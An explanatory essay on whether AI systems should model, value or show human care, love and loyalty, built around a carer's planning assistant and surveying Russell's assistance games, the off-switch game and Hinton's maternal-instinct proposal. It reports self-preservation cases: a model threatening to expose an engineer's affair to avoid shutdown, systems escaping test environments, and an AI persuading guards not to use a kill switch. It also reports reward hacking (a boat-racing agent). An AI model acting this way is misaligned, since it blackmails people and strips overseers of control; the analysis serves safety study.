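# Should AI Systems Model or Value Human Care, Love and Loyalty?

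## What it means to model, weigh, share or show an emotion

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) cites a survey in which a third of UK citizens had used artificial intelligence (AI) for emotional support. Many of the decisions people want help with also involve someone they love, for whom they will give up money, sleep and opportunities, often knowingly. Computer scientists, philosophers and psychologists disagree about what an AI system should do with such attachments. They disagree partly about values and partly about facts, but much of the disagreement comes from confusing several different things a machine might do with an emotion.

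Suppose Maya looks after her father, who has dementia. Her employer offers her paid overtime, and later she gets an offer for a job abroad. She asks an AI assistant to plan her week, and then her year.

### Four things the assistant might do

The assistant might model Maya's love for her father, representing it well enough to explain and predict what she will do or feel. With a good model, it could foresee that she will refuse a shift if nobody else can sit with him, or that a plan to move him into a home would distress her even if she agreed to it. It might also value her love, giving it weight in the choice of a plan apart from its use in prediction. It might have its own concern for Maya or her father, and aim at their good for their sake. And it might speak to her in a warm, reassuring way, whatever causes it to do so.

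Any of these can occur without the others. An employer's scheduling program could model Maya's love accurately and use the model to find the evening when she will give in to worry about money. A simple calendar that never books anything over the hours she sets aside for her father gives her attachment weight without modeling it. An assistant concerned for Maya alone might press her to take the job abroad because she would sleep better there, treating her love for her father as an obstacle, and it might do so in flat prose. A company can show warmth by writing one kind greeting and sending it to every customer.

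Psychologists distinguish cognitive empathy, which is knowing what another person feels, from affective empathy, which is also feeling it. Neither amounts to concern. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy*, concern for someone in need may require no matching feeling, only a detached recognition that she is suffering. Conversely, a friend so overwhelmed by Maya's distress that he has to leave the room shares her feeling but has no attention left for her.

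The difference matters for interpreting test results. Most current assistants run on a language model, a program that learns from a very large body of text to predict the next word. *Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that on standardized psychological tests, large models consistently outscored people, including psychology students, on cognitive empathy, while large and small models alike scored significantly below people on affective empathy. These results don't prove that the models know about emotions without feeling them, because the tests measure only the answers a program gives. A high score on affective empathy would hardly have shown that a model felt anything. *Why We Need a New Framework for Emotional Intelligence in AI* (2025) proposes a more careful description: current systems have "emotion-related competencies", such as tracking how a person appraises their situation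 and adjusting the tone of a reply.

Showing warmth is the easiest of the four to observe and to misread. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) lists simulated enthusiasm, validation of the user's feelings and a supportive emotional tone as components of warmth. *SENSE-7* (2025), a scheme for measuring how empathetic users find a chatbot, includes sentences such as "I really care about your well-being" and treats them as outward display, since the system may have no internal mechanism of concern. Users often make the same distinction. Almost all the participants in *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes, Behaviors* (2026) regarded a chatbot's empathy as a simulation, and one explained that people can know this and still find it comforting.

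But readers do infer motives from a text's wording. Festor and colleagues gave 641 people short pieces of advice to a friend facing a breakup, half by human writers and half by GPT-4, an old OpenAI model. Each reader rated five texts on a five-point scale. GPT-4's texts averaged 4.23 and the human texts 3.92 on whether the author seemed motivated to engage empathetically. The two did not reliably differ on whether the author seemed to have felt something similar. Earlier experiments had found that people rate a text lower once they believe a machine wrote it, but here the label made no significant difference. The sample was favourable, because Festor and colleagues picked the texts that other readers had found most human, from a batch whose authors had been told to sound human. Even so, the result is a warning, because readers credited authors with concern on the basis of a few sentences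 that would have read the same without any concern behind them. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) separates what a companion chatbot produces from what it feels, and holds that researchers can study the output without settling the question of feeling.

### Care, love and loyalty

"Care" can mean a kind of work or a kind of motive. A paid stranger can wash and feed Maya's father without minding much what becomes of him. The motive can be defined as wanting someone else's good for their own sake. Some philosophers use the word more broadly. In *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI*, Rousse (2026) says that to care about people and projects is for them to matter to you at all. He treats this as a set of skills, not a feeling of affection, and in this sense drug cartels care about their operation. Rousse takes up the philosopher John Haugeland's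 remark that the trouble with AI is that computers "don't give a damn". If Haugeland is right, the assistant has no concern of its own for Maya, but it might still be able to model her love, weigh it in a plan or speak kindly.

Whether a machine needs feelings in order to care depends on what caring is, and philosophers of love disagree about that. Harry Frankfurt held that love is a matter of the will. On his account, to care about someone is to have fairly stable motives that shape one's preferences and limit one's conduct, and feelings are secondary. An engineer who asked whether the assistant cares about Maya in this sense would look at what it persistently aims at, including when nobody rewards it. Annette Baier described love as a special emotional interdependence between people, in which one person's indifference hurts the other. A program with steady aims and no feelings would not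 meet that description. Both philosophers were describing human love, not proposing a test for machines, but people who argue about caring AI often have one account or the other in mind without saying so.

Love involves more than care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Love* (2005) describes the love of persons, roughly, as caring about someone as the person she is, for her own sake. It adds that one can care about a dog for its own sake in a way that is not personal enough for love. Love is one kind of attachment, a lasting bond to a particular person or group. It differs from general benevolence, which is goodwill towards anyone who could benefit, because nobody else can take the loved person's place. Maya might be glad if a better nurse took over from her, but she would not accept a better father in place of her own. Philosophers say that the loved person is not "fungible", whereas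 banknotes are, since two five-dollar bills can replace a ten with no loss.

It is hard to say why she should not. If she loves her father for his wit and patience, then another man with more of both would seem to deserve her love more. Dementia may also take both qualities from her father. Jennifer Whiting and Neil Delaney answer that a shared history gives a person reason to go on loving this individual and not someone similar. David Brink doubts that the history adds any justification beyond the qualities that first earned the love, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on love leaves the matter unsettled. The assistant does not need to settle it, but it should not represent Maya's love as a response to her father's present qualities. If it did, it would predict that she will visit less as he declines, and its plan for her year would go wrong when she most needs a good one.

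Loyalty is standing by a particular person or group even when doing something else would benefit one more. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Loyalty* offers a working definition of it as a disposition to persist in an attachment that one values for itself, at a possible loss to oneself, so as to protect the other's interests or at least not endanger them. Loyalty depends more on conduct than on feeling. A lawyer can be loyal to a client she does not much like, and a son may love his mother and still fail to stand by her. Loyalty can also serve a bad cause, since people are loyal to gangs as well as to families.

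George Fletcher argued that loyalty always involves a rival, a third party whose appeal the loyal person refuses. The encyclopedia entry rejects this claim, and Maya's case supports the entry's view. Nobody is competing with her father for her time. Self-interest pulls her away, which here means the pursuit of her own well-being, or how well her life goes apart from her concern for others. The overtime would ease her finances, and the job abroad might greatly advance her career.

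Both love and loyalty are hard to reconcile with strict impartiality. The eighteenth-century philosopher William Godwin asked what "magic" there is in the pronoun "my" that it should override impartial truth. A planner who followed Godwin might send Maya abroad and have her give part of the higher salary to people worse off than her father. R. M. Hare offered a partial reconciliation. He argued that if mothers cared equally for all the world's children, those children would probably be less well provided for, so partiality is good for people in general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on loyalty objects that this may miss the source of the obligation, which lies less in the child's needs than in the fact that the child is one's own. Similarly, Maya looks after her father because he is her father, not because doing so is an efficient way of distributing care for the elderly.

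### How a machine gets a goal

An assistant that plans Maya's week needs a way to rank possible weeks. In economics, a person's utility is a number that ranks outcomes by how much she wants them. It includes her concern for others, so it can differ from her well-being. Maya may rank staying with her father above a job abroad and correctly expect her own life to go worse as a result. Some models connect utility and well-being with a "care weight", the number by which she multiplies her father's well-being when making her own choices. Treating utility and well-being as the same thing hides her sacrifice, because she then seems only to be getting what she wants.

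The corresponding idea in AI is the reward function, a rule that assigns a number to each action in each situation. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to act in the ways that earn the highest total. *Computational Frameworks for Human Care* (Christian, 2025) describes a case where this went wrong. A researcher at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat race and rewarded it for points in the game, but it left the track for a harbour where items that gave points kept reappearing, and circled there endlessly. Similarly, if Maya's assistant earned its reward from her income, it would fill her evenings with overtime and neglect her father, not because anyone told it to but because the reward function left him out.

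Because people find it so hard to write down what they want, researchers developed inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers a person's goal from behaviour. The program watches what a person does, works out which reward function would explain it, and then pursues that function on her behalf. A robot that sees her reach for a cup of coffee should bring it to her, not get one for itself. From a month of refused shifts, the assistant could infer that Maya puts her father before extra pay, but it could also infer that she is tired or dislikes her manager. Christian points out that behaviour is also not always a good guide to what someone would want on reflection. He gives the example of a compulsive gambler, whose gambling a machine would enable if it faithfully adopted the goals his habits suggest.

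A later method uses a person's judgments instead of a formula or a demonstration. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by showing a person pairs of video clips and asking which came closer to one. It took a few hundred choices, made over about an hour. Companies then applied the same method to language models. People compare two answers, a second program learns to predict which they will prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers that the second program scores highly. As of 2024, most widely used language models had been trained on human ratings of this kind, though some, known as base models, only predict text. Christian compares the outcome to the approval of a focus group. In Maya's case, the people whose preferences shaped the assistant were mostly strangers to her and her father. If those raters resemble the readers in Festor's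 experiment, they will also have rewarded answers that sound caring, and this training could then produce a warm manner whether or not it produced anything else.

### Four views and five questions

Some think the assistant only needs to learn what Maya wants, since her father's welfare is among the things she wants. Others, including Geoffrey Hinton, think a very capable machine will treat people well only if it cares about them itself. Hinton proposes giving AI something like a mother's instincts. Christian represents the position that good care empowers people to care for each other, so the assistant should help Maya look after her father without slowly taking her place. Still others want the assistant only to draw up the rota, without reading Maya's feelings or imitating any.

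These views differ on five questions. Does predicting what Maya will do require a separate term for her care and her loyalty? How much should her attachment count in the plan, especially when she sacrifices a lot for it, and does the assistant owe loyalty to her, to her father or to the company that runs it? Could engineers build concern for people into a machine, and would it last as the machine learned and became more capable? What do language models represent about emotion, and do those representations guide what they do? When the assistant gently tells Maya that she is doing her best, does the gentleness make its help better or worse?

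## The view that learning what people want is enough

The best-known defender of this view is Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and co-author of a widely used textbook on AI. His essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* restates three principles from his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine's only aim should be to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible. It should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate source of information about them.

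The principles do not mention love or loyalty, and on this view they do not need to. If Maya would turn down a promotion to stay near her father, that is one of her preferences, and a machine that aims to satisfy her preferences has to take it into account. The machine does not need to feel anything for her or her father. Russell notes that an employer has to pay or persuade employees because they have other things to do, whereas the robot "has no interests of its own".

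Russell's case starts from the failure of what he calls the standard model, in which people write down an objective and the machine pursues it. In the Future of Life Institute's *Human Compatible* (2019), a podcast interview about the book, he imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to go to the airport and then learns that her child is in the emergency room. A car built on the standard model would still have the airport as its only goal. Nobody thinks to add "unless my child is hurt" to an instruction, because any human driver would know it. Many everyday requests depend on attachments like this, and a programmer who tried to list them all would miss most of them. Russell wants the machine to treat each request as a small piece of evidence about a much larger set of preferences that it only partly knows.

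The view also works well for different kinds of families. An assistant that learned from a woman whose father used to beat her would find out that she does not want to see him, while one with a fixed idea of what daughters owe their fathers would press that idea on her.

### Whose goal the machine adopts

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) warns against a machine that adopts a person's goal as its own, such as a robot that learns to seek coffee for itself because a person wants coffee. The paper proposes giving the machine the fixed objective of getting the person what she wants, so that learning changes only its estimate of what she wants.

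The same mistake would have odder results with Maya's father. A machine that copied her love as its own goal might count an afternoon as a success because it had read to him while she was at work. A machine with the corrected objective would try to free the afternoon for her. It would consider the father's welfare largely because Maya cares about him, and if she stopped caring, it would no longer give him that weight. He would still have preferences of his own, but Russell lists how a machine should act for several people at once among the unsolved problems.

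### How an assistance game works

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned this idea into a formal model, which researchers now call an assistance game. It has two players, a human and a machine, who act in the same world and share one reward function. The function is R(s, a, b; θ), where s is the current situation, a is the human's action, b is the machine's action, and θ is what the human wants. Only the human knows θ. The machine starts with a probability for each possible value of θ.

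At each step both players see the situation and choose an action. The machine also sees what the human did and uses it to update its probabilities about what she wants. Suppose the assistant thinks Maya is equally likely to keep Thursday evenings for her father or to be happy to work then. It estimates that she would refuse a Thursday shift 90 percent of the time in the first case and 30 percent in the second, perhaps because she is tired. One refusal raises the probability that she keeps the evening for him from 50 to 75 percent, and a second raises it to 90. The assistant then picks the action with the highest expected total of present and future reward, averaged over what she might want, and at some point it stops suggesting Thursdays.

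The human has a reason to teach the machine, because she also gains when it learns what she wants. In one example from the 2016 paper, a person makes two items, each a paperclip or a staple, and a robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose she values a paperclip at 0.52 and a staple at 0.48. Working alone, she would make two paperclips, worth 1.04. But a robot that inferred a strong preference from this would make 90 paperclips, worth 46.8 to her, when 50 of each would be worth 50. She does better to make one of each, giving up 0.04 to show the robot that she is nearly indifferent. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning doesn't account for such teaching, because it assumes that people act as if nobody were learning from them.

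### Why uncertainty favours asking

Russell attaches most importance to a result about switching machines off. In *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it. In Quanta Magazine's example, a robot could book a woman an expensive hotel room. The robot estimates that the booking's value to her could be anything from −40 to +60, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0.

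If every value in that range is equally likely, the booking is good for her 60 percent of the time and worth 30 on average in those cases. She will approve it then and refuse it otherwise, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18, compared with 10 for booking at once. The extra 8 comes from the bad bookings she prevents. The general proof works the same way. As long as the human chooses in her own interest, and the action might turn out either good or bad for her, a machine that aims at her good does better by leaving her able to switch it off, even if it has no affection for her or respect for her authority.

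People also make mistakes, however, and these weaken the argument. On the hotel numbers, suppose she gives the wrong answer with probability e, however much is at stake. Asking is then worth 18 − 26e, which falls below 10 once e exceeds about 31 percent. If the robot were certain that the booking was worth exactly +10, even a tiny chance of error would make asking the worse choice. For a machine whose estimate follows a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive the incentive to wait as

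Δ = σ² E[π′] − |μ| Pr(C).

Pr(C) is the probability that the human overrules the machine's best guess, and E[π′] measures how much more likely she is to approve an action as it gets better for her. The machine does better to wait for her answer when it is unsure and her answers reflect her interests. The paper's counterexample is a car that is driving a toddler to preschool and should not give the child an off switch.

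This result is uncomfortable for carers because the more evidence an assistant has that Maya is too exhausted to judge well, the weaker its reason to let her overrule it. Making the assistant extremely uncertain about what she wants would not solve this, because it would then be of little use to her. The model also assumes that her decision is the assistant's only source of information about what she wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that an assistant with another source might disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

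Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, proved similar results for a machine that learns utilities from a person's choices. They found that when the person sometimes errs, uncertainty is necessary for the machine to defer, but not always sufficient. In 1,000 simulations with 30 noisy choices each, a machine that kept only its best estimate never deferred, while machines that represented their uncertainty sometimes did. If each question takes some of the person's time, a machine with no uncertainty never asks, even when the person is perfectly rational.

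### From toy problems to Minecraft

For years researchers could solve assistance games only with about ten possible goals or fewer, such as collecting lemons or gemstones on a small grid. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) made the computation exponentially easier and relaxed the assumption that the human is rational. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, including Russell, 2025) went much further. Its assistant helps a player build a house in a version of the video game Minecraft. Only the player sees the blueprint, and there are more than 10^400 possible goals. A neural network predicts the finished house and the player's next move. A search procedure adapted from AlphaZero, a program that mastered Go and chess, uses those predictions to choose the assistant's actions.

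With simulated players, the assistant built about a quarter of the house and reduced the player's own actions from 245 to 179. Human players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant that had learned by imitating a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. They particularly liked how it learned from corrections. After a player broke one or two misplaced blocks, the assistant would break the other misplaced ones itself.

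The method works for goals far more complex than lemons, but a house is still an easy case. The players had a blueprint, and Maya has no such plan for the next five years. Each correct block also earned one point no matter who placed it, whereas Maya may want to give her father his supper herself. The study also shows that the method depends heavily on the machine's model of people. Laidlaw and colleagues found that models that assumed near-optimal play predicted real players' moves far worse than models that imitated recorded play. They trained their final assistant with a simulated player that combined imitation with planning. They also propose, but did not test, training language models this way, with one model playing a user who has a hidden task and another judging whether the assistant completed it.

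### Exhaustion and guilt

Russell accepts that behaviour is often poor evidence of what someone wants. In the Future of Life Institute interview he mentions Lee Sedol, the Go champion who lost to the program AlphaGo. An observer who assumed Lee played perfectly would have to conclude that he wanted to lose. People are also weak-willed, and they lose their tempers and regret it later.

Caring for someone produces harder cases. After three nights without sleep, Maya might agree to a care home she would reject after a rest. Or she might refuse her brother's offers of help for months out of guilt, although on calmer days she thinks everyone, including her father, would be better off if she accepted.

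Many systems allow for human error with a formula called Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(β × its expected utility). A high β describes someone who nearly always picks the best option, and a β of zero describes someone who picks at random. The formula works well enough when tiredness makes Maya's choices vary at random, but guilt consistently pushes her toward refusing help. The assistant then treats each refusal as further evidence that she wants to do everything alone, and it becomes more confident with every month of data. By the logic of the off-switch game, it also has less and less reason to ask her. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that people depart from the best choice systematically, not just at random.

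A more radical objection comes from the researchers Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann. They showed that the same behaviour fits many combinations of goals and errors, and that favouring simpler explanations does not single out the sensible one. For example, the chess champion Garry Kasparov's wins are consistent with his wanting to lose every game and being very bad at losing. Russell answers by assuming minimal rationality, meaning that people generally make the obvious choice when there is one. On this assumption, someone who takes a thousand-dollar bill over a lump of coal prefers the bill. This seems right, and the assistant could use it to learn a good deal about Maya. If she drives through snow at midnight because her father has fallen, he plainly matters to her. The assistant could learn much less about whether she should take the job abroad, because that choice is not obvious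 to anyone, including Maya.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest treating many mistakes as the result of using limited time and attention sensibly, and giving more weight to decisions made after longer thought. Maya's consent to the care home would then count for little until she had slept. But guilt can last through weeks of reflection, and observing more of her choices will not show whether the guilt distorts her love for her father or is part of it. The assistant could ask her, since Russell counts what people say as behaviour, but she may not know either.

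Preferences also change. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum's argument that people adapt their wants to what is available. A carer who has not had a free weekend in years, for example, may stop wanting one. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) argues that people partly form their preferences through interaction, so a system that only aims to satisfy expressed preferences may succeed by shaping what people want. If an assistant slowly got Maya used to visiting less, her preferences would become easier to satisfy. Russell has argued that recommendation algorithms already change users' tastes to make their clicks more predictable. In Quanta Magazine he suggests that machines learn "meta-preferences", or people's preferences about which changes in themselves they would accept. This is a sensible direction, but his three principles do not settle whether a machine should follow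 Maya's earlier preferences or her later ones.

### Promises, hard choices and reasons

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt that preferences are the right thing to learn. Suppose Maya once promised her father, while he could still understand her, that she would never put him in a home. The usual reward function scores each moment based on the situation at that moment, then adds up the scores. A pleasant day in a good home therefore scores the same whether or not she made the promise, unless an engineer included past promises in the description of the situation. A utility function over whole histories can represent the promise, but it is flexible enough to fit any behaviour. For example, a function that gave 1 to exactly what Maya did and 0 to everything else would fit her behaviour perfectly without helping anyone work out what she wants next.

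Some of Maya's values may also not be comparable. She may find staying and going good in such different ways that neither is better, but they aren't equal either, since a slightly higher salary would not settle the choice. A single utility number cannot represent this, but assistance games can be adapted to handle it. Benavoli and colleagues extended their analysis to people with several competing utilities, and they expect the machine to defer more often in such cases, because several utilities are harder to estimate than one.

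A deeper criticism from Zhi-Xuan and colleagues is that people construct their preferences from values and reasons, and that a machine needs to know these to predict what someone would endorse in a new situation. Maya may have refused three care homes because of her promise, because she feared neglect, or because of the cost. We can't tell which from her refusals alone, but the explanations lead to different predictions if an excellent, affordable home opens across the street. People can also want things for others, such as a parent who wants a child to do well. Utility functions that include other people's utilities capture some of this, but Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that they don't distinguish good influences on someone's preferences from bad ones. For example, Maya might be caring for her father alone because her family expects it of daughters and not of sons.

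A defender of Russell can reply that θ could include promises and reasons, since Laidlaw and colleagues say it can represent any information that encodes the shared goal. Maya can tell the assistant about hers. "Preference" then means little more than whatever matters to her, and the hard part is learning what that is. The criticism works well against programs that reduce a person to a score, but it is weaker against the broader idea of a machine that serves someone while remaining unsure what she values.

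Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems meet the standards of a good assistant rather than satisfy preferences. Such an assistant does not assume it knows what a person wants, puts her values ahead of her momentary requests, and respects other people's interests. When a choice is hard, it helps her understand the options and leaves the decision to her. None of this requires the assistant to love anyone. If Maya asked about the job offer, it would explain what each choice would probably mean for her and her father, remind her of the promise if she had mentioned it, and not tell her which to choose.

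## The view that the machine must itself care about people

The surer Russell's assistant is of its own judgment, and the worse Maya's looks, the less reason it has to let her overrule it. It would have hardly any reason to defer to a toddler. Geoffrey Hinton won the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on artificial neural networks, the technology behind current AI. He thinks we will all be like toddlers next to a superintelligent machine, one far more intelligent than any person. He argues that people can live safely with such a machine only if it cares about them more than it cares about itself.

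Hinton proposed building "maternal instincts" into AI in August 2025 at Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas. He explained his reasoning in a long interview, *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), where he said that he had held the view for only a few months and that other people had thought about it before him. He has repeated the proposal often since, most recently in October 2026 at a science festival in Tenerife and in the Gödel Lecture in Vienna.

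### From survival to motherhood

Hinton's argument for a motherly machine starts from a forecast that superintelligence could arrive within about 20 years, and someone who rejects that forecast has little reason to want such a machine. Not everyone in the field agrees with Hinton. BetaKit's report on a talk he gave in Toronto cites Tim Dettmers of the Allen Institute, who expects physical limits on computing infrastructure to slow progress before superintelligence arrives. Andrew Ng, the former head of Google Brain, shared a stage with Hinton in August 2026 and objected to the story that AI is becoming a separate species that could take over the world.

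An AI agent, a system that acts in the world and doesn't just give advice, has to set itself sub-goals, just as someone who wants to get to America must first get to an airport. Hinton argues that any intelligent agent will notice that it can't achieve anything if it no longer exists, so it will try to survive even if nobody gave it that goal. Control over its surroundings would also help it achieve its other goals. As evidence, he cites a test in which a model read emails suggesting that an engineer was having an affair and was about to switch it off, and then threatened to reveal the affair. *Where AI pioneers Hinton, Li and Ng converge and diverge* (Buntz, 2026) reports that in August 2026 he also cited recent cases of AI systems that had escaped from closed test environments at leading companies.

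The incidents show that systems do dangerous things nobody intended, but they are weaker evidence of a general drive to survive. The reasoning about sub-goals shows only that survival is useful for most goals. A machine will give up survival when that serves its goal better, which is why Russell's machine accepts being switched off. Hinton therefore also needs to show that companies will build machines whose goals differ from ours. At a conference in New York in May 2026, he argued that human beings evolved in competing bands, which made them loyal to their own group and "extremely nasty to the other tribe". He expects the race between companies to build the smartest AI to produce beings that are similarly unkind to us. Lichtenberg (2026), in *The ‘godfather of AI’ says we’re not just creating new beings*, quotes his complaint that everybody is going for more intelligence and nobody is putting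 much effort into making these beings care.

Hinton then argues that people cannot keep such machines submissive. Even if a machine could only talk, it would be much better than people at persuasion. It would persuade the engineer guarding its kill switch not to use it, by explaining that the electricity would then fail and people would starve. He compares the machine's advantage to that of an adult who bribes a three-year-old with candy. He also mocks the hope that a superintelligence will serve as an executive assistant to a boss who gives the orders and takes the credit.

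Yann LeCun, another pioneer of neural networks, doesn't find this hope absurd. In a tweet reported by Futurism, he pointed out that political, business and military leaders often have staff who are smarter than they are, and asked why leading smarter machines should feel threatening. The comparison works for small differences in intelligence, but it is weak evidence about the machines Hinton describes, which would be as far above us as we are above small children. A general's staff also need salaries and fear courts martial, and none of them could outwit everyone else in the country.

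He knows of only one case, a baby and its mother, in which something much less intelligent controls something much more intelligent. The baby can do this, he says, because evolution has shaped the mother so extensively. She cannot bear the sound of crying, hormones reward her for being kind to the baby, other people expect it of her, and she genuinely cares. He concludes that engineers should give up trying to be the boss of a superintelligence and build one that relates to us as a mother does to her child. He adds that the care must be unconditional, since a mother wants a disabled child to do as well as it can even if it will never be as clever as she is.

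A baby's crying moves its mother because she already cares, so "control" is a strange word for the baby's influence. The baby has no plan for her and cannot check what she does, so its safety depends entirely on her motives. Hinton would accept this, since he argues that control in the ordinary sense will fail, but people would then have no other protection if a machine's motives turned out wrong.

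The case is also less unusual than Hinton suggests. Maya's father can no longer follow a conversation about her job offer, yet she arranges where she lives and when she works around his needs. Maternal hormones don't explain her care for him, and natural selection favored care for aging parents less strongly than care for children. This supports Hinton's broader claim that the weak can be safe with the strong if the strong care about them. It also suggests that a mother may not be the best model, because someone who looks after an adult with dementia knows what he wanted when he could still say so.

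A single case, or even several, proves only that such a relation can exist, and gives no method for producing one in a machine. Hinton said at Ai4 that it was not clear to him how to do so. Asked in November 2025 whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really." Balogh (2026), in *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal*, has since tried the idea in a tiny simulated world where a program must bring thirsty people water. Hinton thinks a machine that cared about people would not want to stop, even if it could rewrite itself. He compares it to mothers, most of whom would refuse an offer to turn off their instincts because the baby would suffer.

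He presents this as a fallback. He has called for a ban on developing superintelligence but thinks more powerful AI will come anyway because it is so useful. In Toronto he called the proposal "the best I can do here, so far."

### Why knowing what people feel is not enough

A machine could understand people well and still treat them badly, although a defender of Russell might say that enough understanding would prevent this. In the candy example, the adult has to know what the child likes and how hard it finds waiting. A parent can use that knowledge to get the child through a visit to the doctor, but a kidnapper can use it to get the child into a car. Likewise, an assistant that understood Maya's guilt could reassure her or sell her an expensive monitoring service that her father does not need. A better model of Maya would make the assistant more effective at either task, so something other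 than the model has to determine which one it performs.

Psychopathy, a lasting pattern of callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation, is the usual human example. In the 1990s James Blair and colleagues gave psychopathic offenders short stories that make sense only to someone who can work out what a character is thinking. The psychopathic offenders understood the stories about as well as other offenders did. But their skin showed a weaker stress response than other offenders' to pictures of people in distress, although they reacted normally to threatening pictures. Blair concluded that cognitive empathy can remain largely intact when affective empathy is impaired.

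A later Dutch brain-imaging study, published by Harma Meffert and colleagues in 2013, complicated this. Psychopathic offenders watched films of hands caressing, hurting or rejecting one another, and brain areas that people use for their own actions and feelings responded less in them than in other men. When the researchers told them to try to feel what the people in the films felt, much of the difference disappeared. At least some of these men seem able to share a feeling but not inclined to do so unprompted. This makes the example more worrying for anyone testing a machine, because a test measures what the machine does on request.

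The research supports the part of the argument that says people can understand others well enough to deceive them while feeling little for them. It does not follow that a machine without affective empathy would behave like a psychopath. A con man steals because he wants money or status, and his indifference to his victims only removes a restraint. A scheduling program has no such motive unless its builders supply one, for example by rewarding it for sales. Hinton thinks that capable agents will acquire something similar through their sub-goals, and if he is right, the comparison with a psychopath is much closer.

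The comparison also doesn't show that affective empathy is the cure. A psychopath's lack of any steady aim at his victims' good is what matters to them, and a good emergency nurse can have that aim for her patients while feeling rather little of their panic.

### LeCun's drives and Shear's teammates

LeCun welcomed Hinton's proposal as a simplified version of his own. TechSpot's *Godfathers of AI Geoffrey Hinton and Yann LeCun* quotes a post by LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, describing what he calls "objective-driven AI". Engineers would hardwire the system so that it could act only to complete the objectives people gave it, within guardrails. He considers submission to humans and empathy the two most important guardrails. Below them he wants many simple rules, such as not running people over or swinging an arm near them while holding a kitchen knife. He thinks these would do for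 a machine what instincts and drives do for animals.

The Decoder also reports that LeCun sees the human impulse to protect helpless creatures of other species as a side effect of the parental drive. This helps Hinton's case, because his machines would have to care about a species other than their own. But the precedent is slightly awkward, because people who care for kittens also neuter them and eat other animals.

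LeCun and Hinton agree that machines should be built to care about people, but they disagree about making machines submit to people, which Hinton expects to fail. Their machines would also behave differently. Suppose Maya, exhausted and angry, tells her assistant to cancel her father's nurse for the week. An assistant built to submit would cancel, while one built to empathize would first find out who will give him his medicine. A designer who includes both has to decide which takes priority. Hinton's approach would probably put the father's safety first. LeCun's brief statement doesn't settle the question, and his low-level rules don't help, because no list written in advance would contain this case.

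Emmett Shear, who was briefly interim chief executive of OpenAI, also rejects submission, but he wants AI to be a teammate rather than a mother. a16z's *Emmett Shear on Building AI That Actually Cares* (2025) summarizes his case that the whole effort to control and steer AI is fatally flawed. His alternative, which he calls "organic alignment", is that an AI should learn to care about people the way people naturally come to care about each other, and should be able to refuse harmful requests. He calls current chatbots "narcissistic mirrors". His company, Softmax, works with simulations of many interacting artificial agents. He told Core Memory that he thinks the same general principles govern the alignment of any group of learning agents, whether ants in a colony, people on a team or cells in a body.

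One clear attraction of this view is that caring about someone sometimes means refusing her, and an assistant that could never refuse Maya would be a poor friend to her and a danger to her father. The biological examples are harder to accept as models. Cells in a body share almost all their genes, and the body kills cells that it no longer needs. Most ants in a colony work for offspring that are not their own. Such groups hold together by sacrificing their members, and a person might reasonably not want to belong to a group like that. A human team is a better model, but teams stay fair partly because members can leave or throw a bully out, and Hinton forecasts that we could not throw the machine out. Groups that care strongly about their own members can also be ruthless to outsiders, so much would depend on whether the machines counted all people as members.

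### Whether a machine can have what a mother has

The philosopher Paul Thagard objects that maternal instinct in humans depends on chemistry, physiology and neural mechanisms that computers lack. Boran (2026), in *AI’s ‘maternal instinct’ reveals a narrow view of gender roles*, takes up his point and adds that a machine could at best simulate caring, which would not guarantee how it behaved once its incentives changed. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus goes further, saying that researchers are creating only "interactive fiction" trained to predict the language of real beings, not beings themselves.

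Hinton replies to Marcus that current systems already have subjective experience. He imagines a chatbot with a camera and a robot arm that points at objects. Someone secretly puts a prism in front of the lens, so the chatbot points to one side of the object. When told about the prism, it says that the object was straight ahead but that it had the subjective experience of the object being off to one side. Hinton thinks the chatbot would be using the phrase "subjective experience" just as we do. Few people will find this decisive, since a program could learn to use the phrase correctly from text alone. In October 2026 the consciousness researchers Anil Seth, Ned Block and Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that existing AI systems are not conscious.

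But his proposal can survive even if they are right. On Frankfurt's account of love, a machine with a stable motive to do people good would care about them, and safety depends on that motive. Someone who prefers Baier's emotional account can deny that such a machine loves anyone and still be glad to have it. Biology then matters only because it explains why the motive is so reliable in mothers. Fathers and adoptive mothers often become devoted without pregnancy or birth, so the motive has more than one source even in people. Thagard's point shows that engineers cannot copy the mother's mechanism, but another mechanism might still produce the motive. Boran's worry about changing incentives is more serious because it applies to any mechanism.

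If Hinton is right about experience, his proposal would deliberately create beings that feel things and put our interests above their own. He says little about this drawback.

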